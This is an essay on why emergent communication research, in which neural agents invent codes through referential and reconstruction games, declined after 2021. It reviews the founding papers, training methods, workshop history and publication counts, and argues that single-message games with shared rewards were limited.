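# Why emergent communication research declined after 2021, and what its record teaches about choosing research questions

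## What emergent communication researchers were trying to do

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop among themselves because communicating helps them succeed at a task. Researchers call such a code an emergent language. The agents are neural networks, and in most of this work they start with random weights and no exposure to human language, and nobody tells them what any symbol means.

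Researchers have simulated language evolution on computers for decades, but the modern field began in 2016 and 2017, when machine-learning researchers started training deep networks to invent codes by playing cooperative games. The field had a yearly workshop at the NeurIPS conference from 2017 to 2020. After 2021 it mostly disappeared from the large conferences, while researchers turned to language models trained on text to pursue its most ambitious goal. This history is relevant to research taste, the ability to judge, before results are in, which questions and methods will prove worth the effort. Anyone who joined the field in 2017 had to make that judgement from a handful of papers and the hopes stated in them.

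### How a referential game works

The most common experiment is the referential game. A sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver must use only that message to pick the object from a set of candidates. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) introduced one of the first versions with deep networks and photographs.

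In each round, a program draws pictures of two different things, say a dog and a car, from a collection that covers 463 everyday concepts. It marks one as the target, here the car, and the other is called the distractor. The sender receives both pictures, labeled as target and distractor, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols are numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. The receiver gets the symbol and the two pictures in random order, and picks one. If it picks the car, both agents receive a reward of 1; otherwise both receive 0.

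The agents learn only from the reward, which is enough to give the symbols a use. Suppose the receiver's random starting weights make it point to the car 55 per cent of the time after symbol 7 and 45 per cent after symbol 3. A sender describing a car then wins slightly more often with 7, so training shifts it towards 7. Once the sender uses 7 more for cars than for dogs, the symbol is weak evidence that the target is a car. The receiver now wins more often by pointing to cars after 7, so training strengthens that habit too. The two habits reinforce each other, and after thousands of rounds the pair has a convention. A second pair with different starting weights might settle on 3 for cars and do just as well.

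The process can also stall. Foerster, Assael and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a sender gets no reward for a useful message unless the receiver already interprets it correctly, and that without reward the sender learns to stop sending it. Rewards for good communication are therefore rare early in training.

In the photograph game, after 50,000 training games, the agents picked the right picture in 99 or 100 per cent of test rounds, whatever the setting. One sender design used as many as 58 of the 100 symbols, while a plainer design used only two and still won 99 per cent of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the two symbols as a noisy division into living and non-living things. But a strict division would not distinguish a dog from a cow, so the symbols must also have carried some comparison between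 the two pictures.

*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the game harder. The sender saw only the target, the receiver had to pick it out from among 127 distractors, and a message could be a string of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. One trained pair succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. Strings also allow compositionality, where a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives an example from this work in which the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 stood for food, 2250 for baked food and 5211 for pizza. A symbol's meaning could also depend on its position. Symbol 5747 in first place marked an animal, but in third place it matched no category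 that Havrylov and Titov could recognise.

The other standard set-up is the reconstruction game, in which the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the object from the message alone. The object is often a list of attributes, such as a shape, a colour and a style. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) compares the two agents to the halves of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In the game, the code is a sequence of symbols.

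The two games require messages to carry different amounts of information. In a referential game with two candidates that both agents can see, one bit is in principle enough. An object with three attributes of four values each can take 64 forms, so a receiver that has to reconstruct it needs six bits every time. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* that the referential game has the practical advantage of working with ordinary photographs, because nobody has to define the attributes by hand. Of the 34 studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 22 use a referential game and 10 a reconstruction game (one uses both), and three place the agents in an interactive environment.

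### Learning through discrete symbols

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This requires the error to change smoothly with the weights, and a discrete symbol prevents that. The sender computes a probability for each symbol in its vocabulary and then draws one, say symbol 7. A tiny change to a weight nearly always leaves the result at 7 and occasionally changes it to another symbol, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The receiver's error therefore provides no useful gradient for adjusting the sender's weights.

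Experimenters could avoid the trouble by letting the sender transmit a vector of real numbers. But Lazaridou and Baroni explain that a continuous channel gives each network access to the other's internal state, which in effect fuses the two into one large network. Discrete symbols keep the agents separate. They also resemble human languages, all of which are discrete.

One way round the obstacle is REINFORCE, a rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For a sender it reads:

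$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the object, $m$ the message, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ the probability that a sender with weights $\theta$ gives to that message. $R$ is the reward, $b$ a baseline such as the recent average reward, and $\alpha$ the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make $m$ more likely. If the agents have been winning 60 per cent of rounds, a win counts as +0.4 and moves the weights in that direction, while a loss counts as −0.6 and moves them in the opposite direction. The rule differentiates the probability of the message, which is smooth, and not the symbol itself. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward.

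However, single updates are very noisy. One number scores the whole string, and with 10,000 symbols and 14 positions there are about $10^{56}$ possible full-length strings.

The second method is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It replaces the draw with a smooth imitation of one:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

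The sender's probability for symbol $i$ is $\pi_i$, and $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Adding $g_i$ to each $\log \pi_i$ and taking the symbol with the largest total is exactly equivalent to sampling a symbol from the sender's probabilities. The formula replaces the choice of a single symbol with shares $y_i$ that sum to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread, and when it is near zero, one symbol gets almost the whole share.

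A sender could transmit the shares during training, but they hold more information than a symbol does. When Havrylov and Titov tried this and then tested with real symbols, success fell by up to 20 per cent. The straight-through version sends the receiver only the winning symbol, but computes gradients as if the sender had sent the shares. The sender then learns from the receiver's error in detail instead of from one win-or-lose number.

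This approximation makes the gradient biased. Havrylov and Titov found that after 400 updates, the estimated gradient pointed within 90 degrees of the true one more than 99 per cent of the time. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates as their method, although it did better when messages were a single symbol long. Researchers are still working on such estimators. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) addresses the trade-off that a low temperature reduces the bias but increases the noise.

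Nearly half of the studies in Bailey and colleagues' table use the straight-through method, and about a third use REINFORCE alone. The choice depends partly on the researchers' purpose. Rita and colleagues, who write for linguists, prefer REINFORCE-style training because the smooth method passes the exact error between the agents "as if they were mentally connected", whereas human speakers have no such connection.

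### The founding papers and their ancestors

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) names four papers from 2016 and 2017 as examples of the field's start. The photograph games described above come from two of them.

The earliest work, by Foerster and colleagues, gave agents puzzles they could solve only by sharing information. One was based on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch, which carries one bit. With three agents, every learning method found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate. The DIAL method, which let agents exchange real numbers during training and converted them to bits afterwards, did best when the agents shared one set of weights.

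Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put agents on a simulated plane with coloured landmarks and gave them private goals, such as getting another agent to go to the red landmark. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and each other. They typically uttered the symbol for "go" first, since the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. When Mordatch and Abbeel disabled the symbols and let the agents see each other's gaze, the agents pointed by looking. The training reward penalised using many different symbols, which helped keep the vocabulary tidy.

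The referential and reconstruction games both descend from the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. Game theorists later studied such games as "cheap talk" and found that they have several stable outcomes, among them a precise language, a vague language and no language at all. Neural networks that played these games were therefore not guaranteed to succeed.

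Emergent communication research also grew out of simulations of language evolution. Boldt and Mortensen describe one from 1991, in which Werner and Dyer used a genetic algorithm to train simulated agents, with females emitting signals to guide males towards them. In another, from 2000, Kirby showed that compositional communication can arise without biological evolution when new members of a population must learn from older ones. In 1998 Batali had small recurrent networks send each other the meanings of simple phrases as strings of characters, and found that the strings mirrored the grammar of the phrases. Such studies gave hand-built agents neat symbolic inputs. From 2016, general-purpose networks could play communication games using thousands of noisy photographs, with little tailoring to the task.

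### Four aims

Researchers used much the same games for four different reasons, and the same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. The sender that won 99 per cent of its rounds with two symbols had a code that worked for the game but that nobody could use to hold a conversation.

The most ambitious aim was general intelligence. Havrylov and Titov open their paper by saying that learning to communicate through interaction is often considered a prerequisite for it. The argument was that a system trained on text learns which words occur together, but not how people use them to get things done with others, because it only observes and never acts. Mordatch and Abbeel wrote that systems which imitate human language do not learn why language exists. Lazaridou and colleagues also hoped that agents in simple environments might get smarter by building on one another's progress,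 without researchers having to collect annotated data or involve a human in every round.

Lazaridou and Baroni gave the argument its strongest form in 2020, when they wrote that "by definition" an agent cannot learn to interact from passive exposure to data, even if the data are records of interactions. The poor quality of chatbots at the time gave this claim some support. But whether a system can learn to converse from records of conversation is an empirical question, not a matter of definition. Boldt and Mortensen's 2024 list of applications has no separate entry for general intelligence.

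A second aim was to build agents that could talk with people. The founders knew from the start that an invented code would not be enough for this. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) cited Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment, in which robots left to themselves developed a language with little resemblance to any human one. They concluded that they would have to tie their agents' code to natural language.

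Lazaridou and colleagues tried this by having the sender alternate between the game and an ordinary image-labelling task with 100 object names. On pictures of those objects, the sender then used the conventional name 47 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. They also showed people its one-word messages for pairs of pictures that mostly lay outside the 100 categories, and people chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten raters chose the right picture. The result is modest, but the labels did make it possible for the sender to communicate with humans.

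When Havrylov and Titov pushed their agents' messages towards the statistics of English captions, the agents' success rate dropped from about 96 to about 53 per cent, the same score that a receiver trained on genuine captions achieved. Even then, words did not have to keep their English meanings, so "red" could still stand for something else.

The third aim was scientific. Researchers wanted an experimental model of how language arose. The intermediate stages of human language have left no record, as Rita and colleagues explain, and laboratory experiments with people cannot reproduce large populations or evolutionary timescales. Simulations can, and an experimenter can change one condition and run the simulation again. In an early example, Foerster and colleagues asked why language uses discrete units. They found that noise in a continuous channel pushed their agents' signals into two separate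 clusters, while without noise the signals stayed bunched in the middle.

For this purpose, the agents must develop human-like features on their own, so Rita and colleagues recommend rewarding only success at the task and advise against rewarding compositionality directly. An engineer who wants agents to talk with people has no reason to avoid such rewards.

The last aim was to develop useful communication protocols for machines. Foerster and colleagues were thinking of cases such as robots that train together in a simulator but can afterwards communicate only over a limited-bandwidth channel. Such a protocol doesn't have to resemble human language, and it succeeds if the team earns more reward with the channel than without it. This line of work soon developed its own literature. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) counts Foerster's methods among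 the seminal works and covers later methods that address questions absent from two-player referential games, such as when an agent should send a message and to whom.

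## How far the field declined, and when

The yearly workshops on emergent communication stopped after 2020. The number of conference papers peaked that same year, but most of the drop came in 2022 and 2023. Some researchers carried on throughout, and new papers were still appearing in November 2026.

### The workshops, 2017 to 2022

A workshop at a machine-learning conference is usually a one-day meeting held alongside the main programme, with shorter papers and lighter review. Its organisers have to submit a new proposal each time and explain why the field needs the workshop, so the workshop's description shows what they thought was missing.

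Jakob Foerster, who ran the early experiments with the light-switch riddle, was the lead organiser of the first workshop, according to a speaker biography from NeurIPS (2022). The organisers of NeurIPS's *Emergent Communication Workshop* (2017) described two years of "flourishing activity", but wrote that the recent research was "largely disconnected" from the study of the same question in other fields and from the work of earlier decades. They invited linguists, game theorists and cognitive scientists to help. The talks listed in NeurIPS's *Contributed Talks 2* included Havrylov and Titov's game with strings of symbols, and a paper by Kottur and colleagues, "Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog", which raised one of the main doubts about the field.

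The second year's theme was communication between self-interested agents. In a referential game both agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other. But if a seller profits from exaggeration, the buyer has a reason to ignore whatever the seller says. NeurIPS's *Emergent Communication Workshop* (2018) asked how communication could be credible when each agent maximises its own reward, and noted that early results on negotiation showed this to be "no easy feat". Its organisers also worried that researchers who read only recent machine-learning papers would at best reinvent the wheel, and at worst recycle the same ideas and get stuck in "local optima", which are solutions that no small change can improve, although better ones exist elsewhere.

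In 2019 the organisers subtitled NeurIPS's *Emergent Communication* workshop "Towards Natural Language". They argued that every part of the field, from studying language evolution to building agents that talk with people, needed to bring invented codes closer to human language. They conceded that an invented protocol may be good enough when machines talk only to each other.

The 2020 workshop, NeurIPS's *Talking to Strangers*, was about zero-shot communication, which means communicating with a partner one has never trained with. Because separately trained pairs usually settle on different conventions, agents from different pairs cannot understand each other. The organisers acknowledged that many approaches relied on "extensive amounts of shared training time", while people talk to strangers every day. They divided the participants into teams, gave each an hour to program a bot, and ran a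 tournament in which every bot had to communicate with the other teams' bots.

Michael Bowling, whose group had built poker programs that beat professional players, was an invited speaker that year. He suggested that some unstated principles of multi-agent learning, which emergent communication researchers shared, might be "holding us back". He proposed alternatives to the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard idea of a stable outcome, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

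There was no workshop in 2021. The organisers of the next one, at the ICLR conference in April 2022, counted four predecessors, from 2017 to 2020. (A biographical note in a tutorial from December 2022 credits the NeurIPS series with six years, which fits only if one counts calendar years from 2017 to 2022.)

The 2022 workshop was held online with the theme "New Frontiers". Its organisers sounded confident in the abstract of ICLR's *Emergent Communication*, which described an "explosion" of research and listed applications in language processing, video games and networking. A longer announcement, PhilEvents' *EmeComm @ ICLR 2022* (2022), contains some hints of difficulty. The organisers wanted participants to look for applications and problem settings in other fields, set up one-to-one mentoring to help junior researchers enter this one, and replaced the poster sessions with discussion groups.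 It is hard to tell from this whether the field was spreading or had begun to run short of problems of its own. One of the two runners-up for best paper was about fine-tuning pretrained language models with emergent communication.

The workshop series had no later edition at either conference. Its absence is weak evidence of decline, since it may only mean that nobody had time to write a proposal. Paper counts are a better test.

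### What the publication counts show

*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications, found by searching six databases on 17 June 2024, and sorted them by year and type. In the table below, "other" combines the review's categories of journal articles, theses and grey literature (usually preprints and similar papers outside formal venues). The last column is recalculated without workshop papers.

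| Year | All | Conference | Workshop | Other | All except workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2019 | 33 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| 2020 | 41 | 23 | 8 | 10 | 33 |
| 2021 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| 2022 | 33 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 18 |
| 2023 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2024 (to 17 June) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Excluding workshop papers, the number of papers fell every year from 2020 to 2023, from 33 to 22, 18 and 15, a drop of a little over half. The totals that include workshop papers rebound in 2022 and then drop sharply, because there were 15 workshop papers in 2022, when the ICLR workshop took place, and only one each in 2021 and 2023.

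The workshop papers left out here are a sign of real interest, since there were 15 in one year. But their number depends heavily on whether anyone organised a workshop, so it is a poor measure of how much research was going on. Authors also often present early work at a workshop and publish it at a conference later.

Conference papers fell only slightly in 2021, from 23 to 19, then to 11 in 2022 and 5 in 2023. The non-workshop total fell by 11 papers between 2020 and 2021, and journal articles and grey literature accounted for seven of the 11. By 2023, these two categories together were back at their 2020 level of 10, while conference papers had fallen by almost four-fifths.

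ChatGPT cannot have caused most of the decline in conference papers, although earlier language models may have contributed. The number of conference papers fell by 18 in total, and 12 of that drop had occurred by the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and authors submit conference papers months before they appear.

Peters and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower totals: the lack of recent workshops, the surge of interest in language models, and the delay before new studies become openly available. The lack of workshops directly explains the missing workshop papers. It may also explain some of the missing conference papers, since work from the early workshops often later appeared at conferences such as ICLR, ICML and AAAI.

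### How far to trust the counts

The count depends on what authors called their work, because Peters and colleagues searched mainly for "emergent language" and "emergent communication". The search could easily miss work on training robots to exchange useful signals if it was described as multi-agent reinforcement learning with communication. It could also miss work that moved the same question to language models under another name. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be a change of vocabulary.

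The researchers also chose many of the papers by hand, so a different team would probably have ended up with a somewhat different list. Their searches found 516 different papers, and they added 23 more from reference lists. They rejected 327 of these 539, often for being about subjects such as 5G and radio, and set aside another 31 as only partly relevant. For one database, Semantic Scholar, they picked suitable papers from the first 50 results.

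The counts are so small that a difference of three papers between 2022 and 2023 means little. A fall from 23 conference papers to 5 is too large to be chance, but publication delay may exaggerate it, since some of the seven pieces of grey literature from 2023 may have been preprints that later appeared at a conference.

The 2024 figure also makes it unclear how long the decline lasted. Twelve papers in five and a half months is a pace of about 26 a year, more than in 2021. Six conference papers had already appeared, one more than in all of 2023. This projection is rough because papers do not appear evenly through the year, but 2023 may have been the low point. Peters and colleagues expected the 2024 count to rise.

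Reviews by other researchers do not settle how far the field declined, or when. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, wrote that the field had "seen a growing number of publications in recent years", which seems to contradict the table. But Brandizzi chose papers by following references and using a tool that maps the links between them, and gave no yearly count. The remark is true up to 2020, and the totals also grew from 23 in 2021 to 33 in 2022. It does not hold for conference papers after 2020.

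Bailey and colleagues' review of compositionality tabulates 34 main studies, which give another rough series. The yearly counts from 2017 to 2024 are 2, 2, 4, 9, 6, 3, 7 and 1. The peak is again in 2020, but 2023 is second. Bailey and colleagues chose studies for their contribution to one topic and did not try to be complete, so the counts reflect when the work they found interesting came out more than the size of the field.

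### The growth of everything else

None of these counts is adjusted for the growth of machine learning. If conferences double in size while a field publishes the same number of papers, the field's share halves, and it shrinks further if the field publishes fewer.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five conferences from 2017 to 2025. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, papers about large language models rose from almost none to roughly 445 in 2025. The number of papers on many smaller topics stayed about the same while the conference grew, so their share fell. By Peters and colleagues' count, emergent communication did worse, because its number of papers also fell.

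*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) divides the number of papers on a topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021. For large language models, the ratio is 2.39. The same calculation on the non-workshop papers in the table gives 45/79, or 0.57, and doubling the part-year figure for 2024 raises it only to 0.72. The two studies draw on different collections of papers, so the comparison is approximate.

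Other topics shrank in the same years as emergent communication. *How Does Research Evolve?* found that the five topics that declined most were all in machine learning. They included graph learning, fairness theory and offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience without acting. Lessons drawn from the decline of emergent communication have to allow for these other declines, which affected subjects with different methods and weaknesses.

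### Where the organisers went

Several people who had built the field took up work on language models, but the record does not show that they left suddenly. Angeliki Lazaridou, who co-founded the NeurIPS workshop series and helped organise its 2020 edition, worked in both areas for at least a year. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), in its reference list, names Lazaridou among the many co-authors on DeepMind's paper about Gopher, a large language model from December 2021. Lazaridou also co-authored a large emergent communication study at ICLR in 2022 and taught a tutorial on the subject that December.

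In their tutorial *Emergent Language-Based Coordination In Deep Multi-Agent Systems*, Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou (2022) wrote that with the rise of pretrained language models "the emphasis is now shifting" from small from-scratch experiments to how such models could interact through a language-like channel. They split the practical session between the two approaches. In the first half, participants would examine the messages of agents that had learned a code through a picture game. In the second, they would search automatically for prompts that extract information from a language model.

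They called the field an emerging area and did not present this as its end. Marco Baroni had recently won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council to work on emergent communication. They also acknowledged that most simulations used a single pair of agents exchanging a single message, and that there was no evidence that the resulting codes would work with new partners. The 2020 workshop had set out to solve this second problem.

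Other researchers moved closer to the study of human language evolution. In 2022 Florian Strub, a co-author of the same large ICLR study, introduced machine-learning methods at *Machine Learning and the Evolution of Language* (ml4evolang), a workshop in Kanazawa, Japan. Michael Noukhovitch, one of the 2020 organisers, spoke there about language drift, in which a code moves away from ordinary human usage.

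### A partial successor

In December 2024 NeurIPS again hosted a workshop on learning language through games, but in this one, Language Gamification (2024), the learners were language models. Its organisers argued that developers still trained such models mostly by imitation and from people's preferences. They suspected that a lack of interaction caused weaknesses such as limited planning, and proposed fine-tuning the models through games with other agents. They cited simulations of language emergence as part of their inspiration.

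This is close to the founders' argument against learning from text alone. Some of the same people were also involved. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Language Gamification* workshop included Strub, by then at the language-model company Cohere, and Mathieu Rita, then at Meta, who had published experiments on emergent languages. Its programme lists Foerster as a co-author of two papers. However, none of the ten organisers of the 2020 workshop organised this one.

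The largest difference is that agents trained from scratch have to invent a code, while a language model already has English and learns to use it better. The 2024 workshop therefore kept the older field's interest in interaction but gave up its central experiment. The *Call for Papers* (2026) for a similar workshop, the LM Playschool Workshop, asked for research on language agents that learn through conversation and shared goals, with successful communication as one possible training signal.

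### Activity in 2025 and 2026

Peters and colleagues' series ends in June 2024. Individual papers and events since then show that work continues, but not how much. Researchers still run experiments with agents trained from scratch, as in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), which appeared as recently as November. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) returns to the theme of the 2020 workshop, with agents that communicate by sketching and must be understood by groups they have not trained with.

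ACL, a major conference, also still publishes a little work on the subject. Its July 2026 proceedings include at least two long papers on it: *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2026) and *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2026). The long papers are numbered up to at least 1,494, so two papers are about one in 750.

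Alongside this work, researchers have started to put language models into the old games. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes research on whether such models can replace the field's simple agents, and *GlossoGen* (2026) studies the languages that teams of them develop. In May 2026 the Kempner Institute at Harvard held a two-day meeting, *Invented, Constructed, and Emergent Languages in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), on languages that artificial agents create or evolve. These projects belong to a neighbouring field if emergent communication requires agents to start without any human language. If it requires only that agents develop a new code because it helps them with a task, then part of the field has moved to language models, and a count of papers on from-scratch agents would overstate its decline.

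"Declined after 2021" therefore best describes conference papers, which fell from 19 in 2021 to 5 in 2023. Total research output peaked in 2020 and fell by closer to half than three-quarters. The field's share of machine learning research must have shrunk further, though nobody has measured by how much. The phrase should not be taken to mean that researchers abandoned the subject, or that output was still falling in 2024.

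## What single-turn games could and could not show

One proposed reason for the decline is that the field's games were too simple to produce anything like a language. In the standard design, two agents keep fixed roles, the sender sends one message, and both agents get the same reward. The receiver cannot reply to ask what the sender meant, and the agents have nothing to bargain over because they share a reward. Some of the field's founders also saw this simplicity as a weakness. Baroni and colleagues promised in their 2022 tutorial to discuss work that went "beyond simplistic simulations".

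The criticism is partly about these missing features of conversation and partly about the codes the agents developed. Agents could win the game using codes that didn't describe anything a person would recognise.

### How common the standard design was

Peters and colleagues list the papers in their review by type of game. Counting the entries gives the totals below. A paper that uses several games appears in several rows.

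| Type of game | What the agents do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The receiver picks the target from a set of candidates | 86 |
| Grid world | The agents act on a board of squares | 45 |
| Reconstruction | The receiver rebuilds the object from the message | 32 |
| Question and answer | The receiver can ask follow-up questions over several rounds | 10 |
| Continuous world | The agents act in a continuous space | 10 |
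| Other | Various tasks, such as negotiation | 17 |

Of the 181 papers, nearly half used a referential game, and 108 (60 per cent) used either a referential or a reconstruction game. Only 10 used a game with questions and answers. But a quarter used a grid world, so the criticism does not apply to the whole field. Most studies gave the agents a fully shared reward, and Peters and colleagues found only one in which the agents had fully opposed interests.

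Peters and colleagues argue that fixed roles produce directives rather than conversation, because the listener learns to obey the speaker instead of making informed choices. In the photograph game, symbol 7 could mean "the target is a car" or "pick the car", and the agents would behave the same way in either case, since the receiver has only one use for the information. The two meanings would lead to different behavior only if the receiver could use the same fact differently, for example by approaching cars in some rounds and avoiding them in others. Peters and colleagues suggest assigning the roles at random. This would teach both agents to send and receive, but each message would still work as an instruction.

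### How little information the game requires

A receiver needs $\log_2 N$ bits of information to pick one object out of $N$ equally likely candidates. With one distractor that is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and with 127 distractors it is $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits. This requirement does not depend on how detailed the photographs are or how much the channel can carry. Havrylov and Titov's game required only 7 bits, although its messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 could hold about 186.

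These minimum figures apply when the sender can see all the candidates, which is why two symbols were enough in the original photograph game. A sender that sees only the target has to be more specific, because it does not know what the target will appear next to. Suppose it sorts all possible pictures into $K$ equally large groups and names the target's group. A single distractor falls into the same group with probability $1/K$, and the receiver then has to guess, so the agents win with probability

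$$1-\frac{1}{2K}$$

With two groups the agents win 75 per cent of the time, with 10 groups 95 per cent and with 100 groups 99.5 per cent. The sender could sort pictures by species, by the brightness of one corner or at random, and the agents would win just as often as long as the receiver knew the groups. The reward therefore does not directly favour the categories people use, and the agents are likely to settle on whichever groups their networks can most easily tell apart.

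Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved a general version of this. They call a code semantically consistent if two objects that share a message are, on average, more alike than two objects picked at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \,\big|\, S(x_1)=S(x_2)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the message for object $x$, and $\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$ is the distance between two objects. In a referential game with randomly drawn distractors, any code that uses all its messages equally often, even one that assigns them at random, can achieve the best possible score with a suitable receiver. In a reconstruction game, where the loss is the distance between the receiver's guess and the original, the best codes must be semantically consistent, provided the sender can use such a code. If a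 dog and a telephone share a message, the receiver's best guess is something in between, which is far from both.

The proof assumes a receiver that can learn any rule. Real networks have to deal with images they have never seen, so they cannot rely on memorising an arbitrary assignment of messages to images. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore also trained agents on images of coloured shapes, with 40 distractors in the referential game. They compared the resulting codes with random codes that sorted the images into groups of the same sizes. Images that shared a message varied 18 per cent less than in the random codes after referential training, and 48 per cent less after reconstruction training. The referential agents' codes were thus not arbitrary, but they were less orderly than the reconstruction agents' codes. Even so, the referential agents picked the target 62 per cent of the time, against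 32 per cent for the reconstruction agents, whose choice was the candidate closest to their reconstruction. On handwritten digits, however, the reconstruction agents had both the more orderly code and the higher accuracy, so an orderly code does not always reduce accuracy.

### Agents that could communicate about noise

Six years before this proof, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that agents playing with real photographs did develop codes of this kind. They rebuilt the photograph game with the same 463 concepts and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two things, so a sender looking at one beaver had to help a receiver looking at another. Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced this second version to stop agents from relying on incidental details.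 As in the original experiments, the agents received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers, computed by a separate network already trained to recognise objects.

Bouchacourt and Baroni ran each version with 100 sets of random starting weights. With the same photographs, 96 of the 100 pairs learned to win at least 80 per cent of the time. With different photographs, only 19 did. They then took the best pair from each version and replaced the numbers representing the photographs with random ones. The table shows the percentage of rounds these pairs won. Guessing would win 50 per cent.

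| Trained with | Tested with same photographs | Tested with different photographs | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The agents had never encountered noise in training, and noise contains no objects to name, so Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two inputs. They also swapped the target and the distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, and the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. This fits a comparison such as "the one with the higher value". However, a sender that had many symbols and named each input separately would also usually change its symbol, so the test is not decisive.

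Stronger evidence comes from which pictures the networks treated as similar. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the similarity between every pair of pictures, both in the input and in each agent's internal representations. The two agents' similarities correlated with each other at 0.98, but with those of the input at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender. The agents came to agree with each other by moving away from the categories already in the input.

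Bouchacourt and Baroni wrote that the agents' representations did not capture conceptual properties "at all", which is too strong for the version with different photographs. Agents trained on it won 83 per cent of rounds in which they saw two different beavers, so they must have used something that photographs of beavers share. The sender's representations of pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals, were also slightly more similar to each other than the input representations were. The noise test shows that the code could work without concepts, but the agents may still have used some.

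Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, say that this finding was one reason later researchers tended to use artificial symbolic inputs, where they could spot such strategies more easily. This made the experiments easier to interpret, but researchers gave up the realistic pictures that had distinguished the new field from older simulations.

### Harder games with one message

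Dessì and colleagues went back to photographs, using 1.3 million from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Their agents learned to process images from scratch. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target from 128 candidates. During training, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the images so the two agents saw different versions of the same photograph.

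Pairs of agents trained with different numbers of distractors were all tested on new photographs with the full 128 candidates, where guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. Pairs trained with one distractor, the usual number in the early experiments, chose correctly 7.3 per cent of the time. Success rose to 63.2 per cent with 31 training distractors, 76.1 per cent with 63 and 81.5 per cent with 127.

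The agents that scored 7.3 per cent had still learned their own game. In a test with a single distractor, on categories absent from training, they won 87.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.4 per cent for agents trained with 127 distractors. Their code was too coarse for the harder test. A sender that sorted pictures into nine equal groups, for example, would win 94 per cent of rounds with one distractor but only 7 per cent with 127. Some of the difference may also arise because agents trained with fewer distractors had fewer comparisons to learn from in each round.

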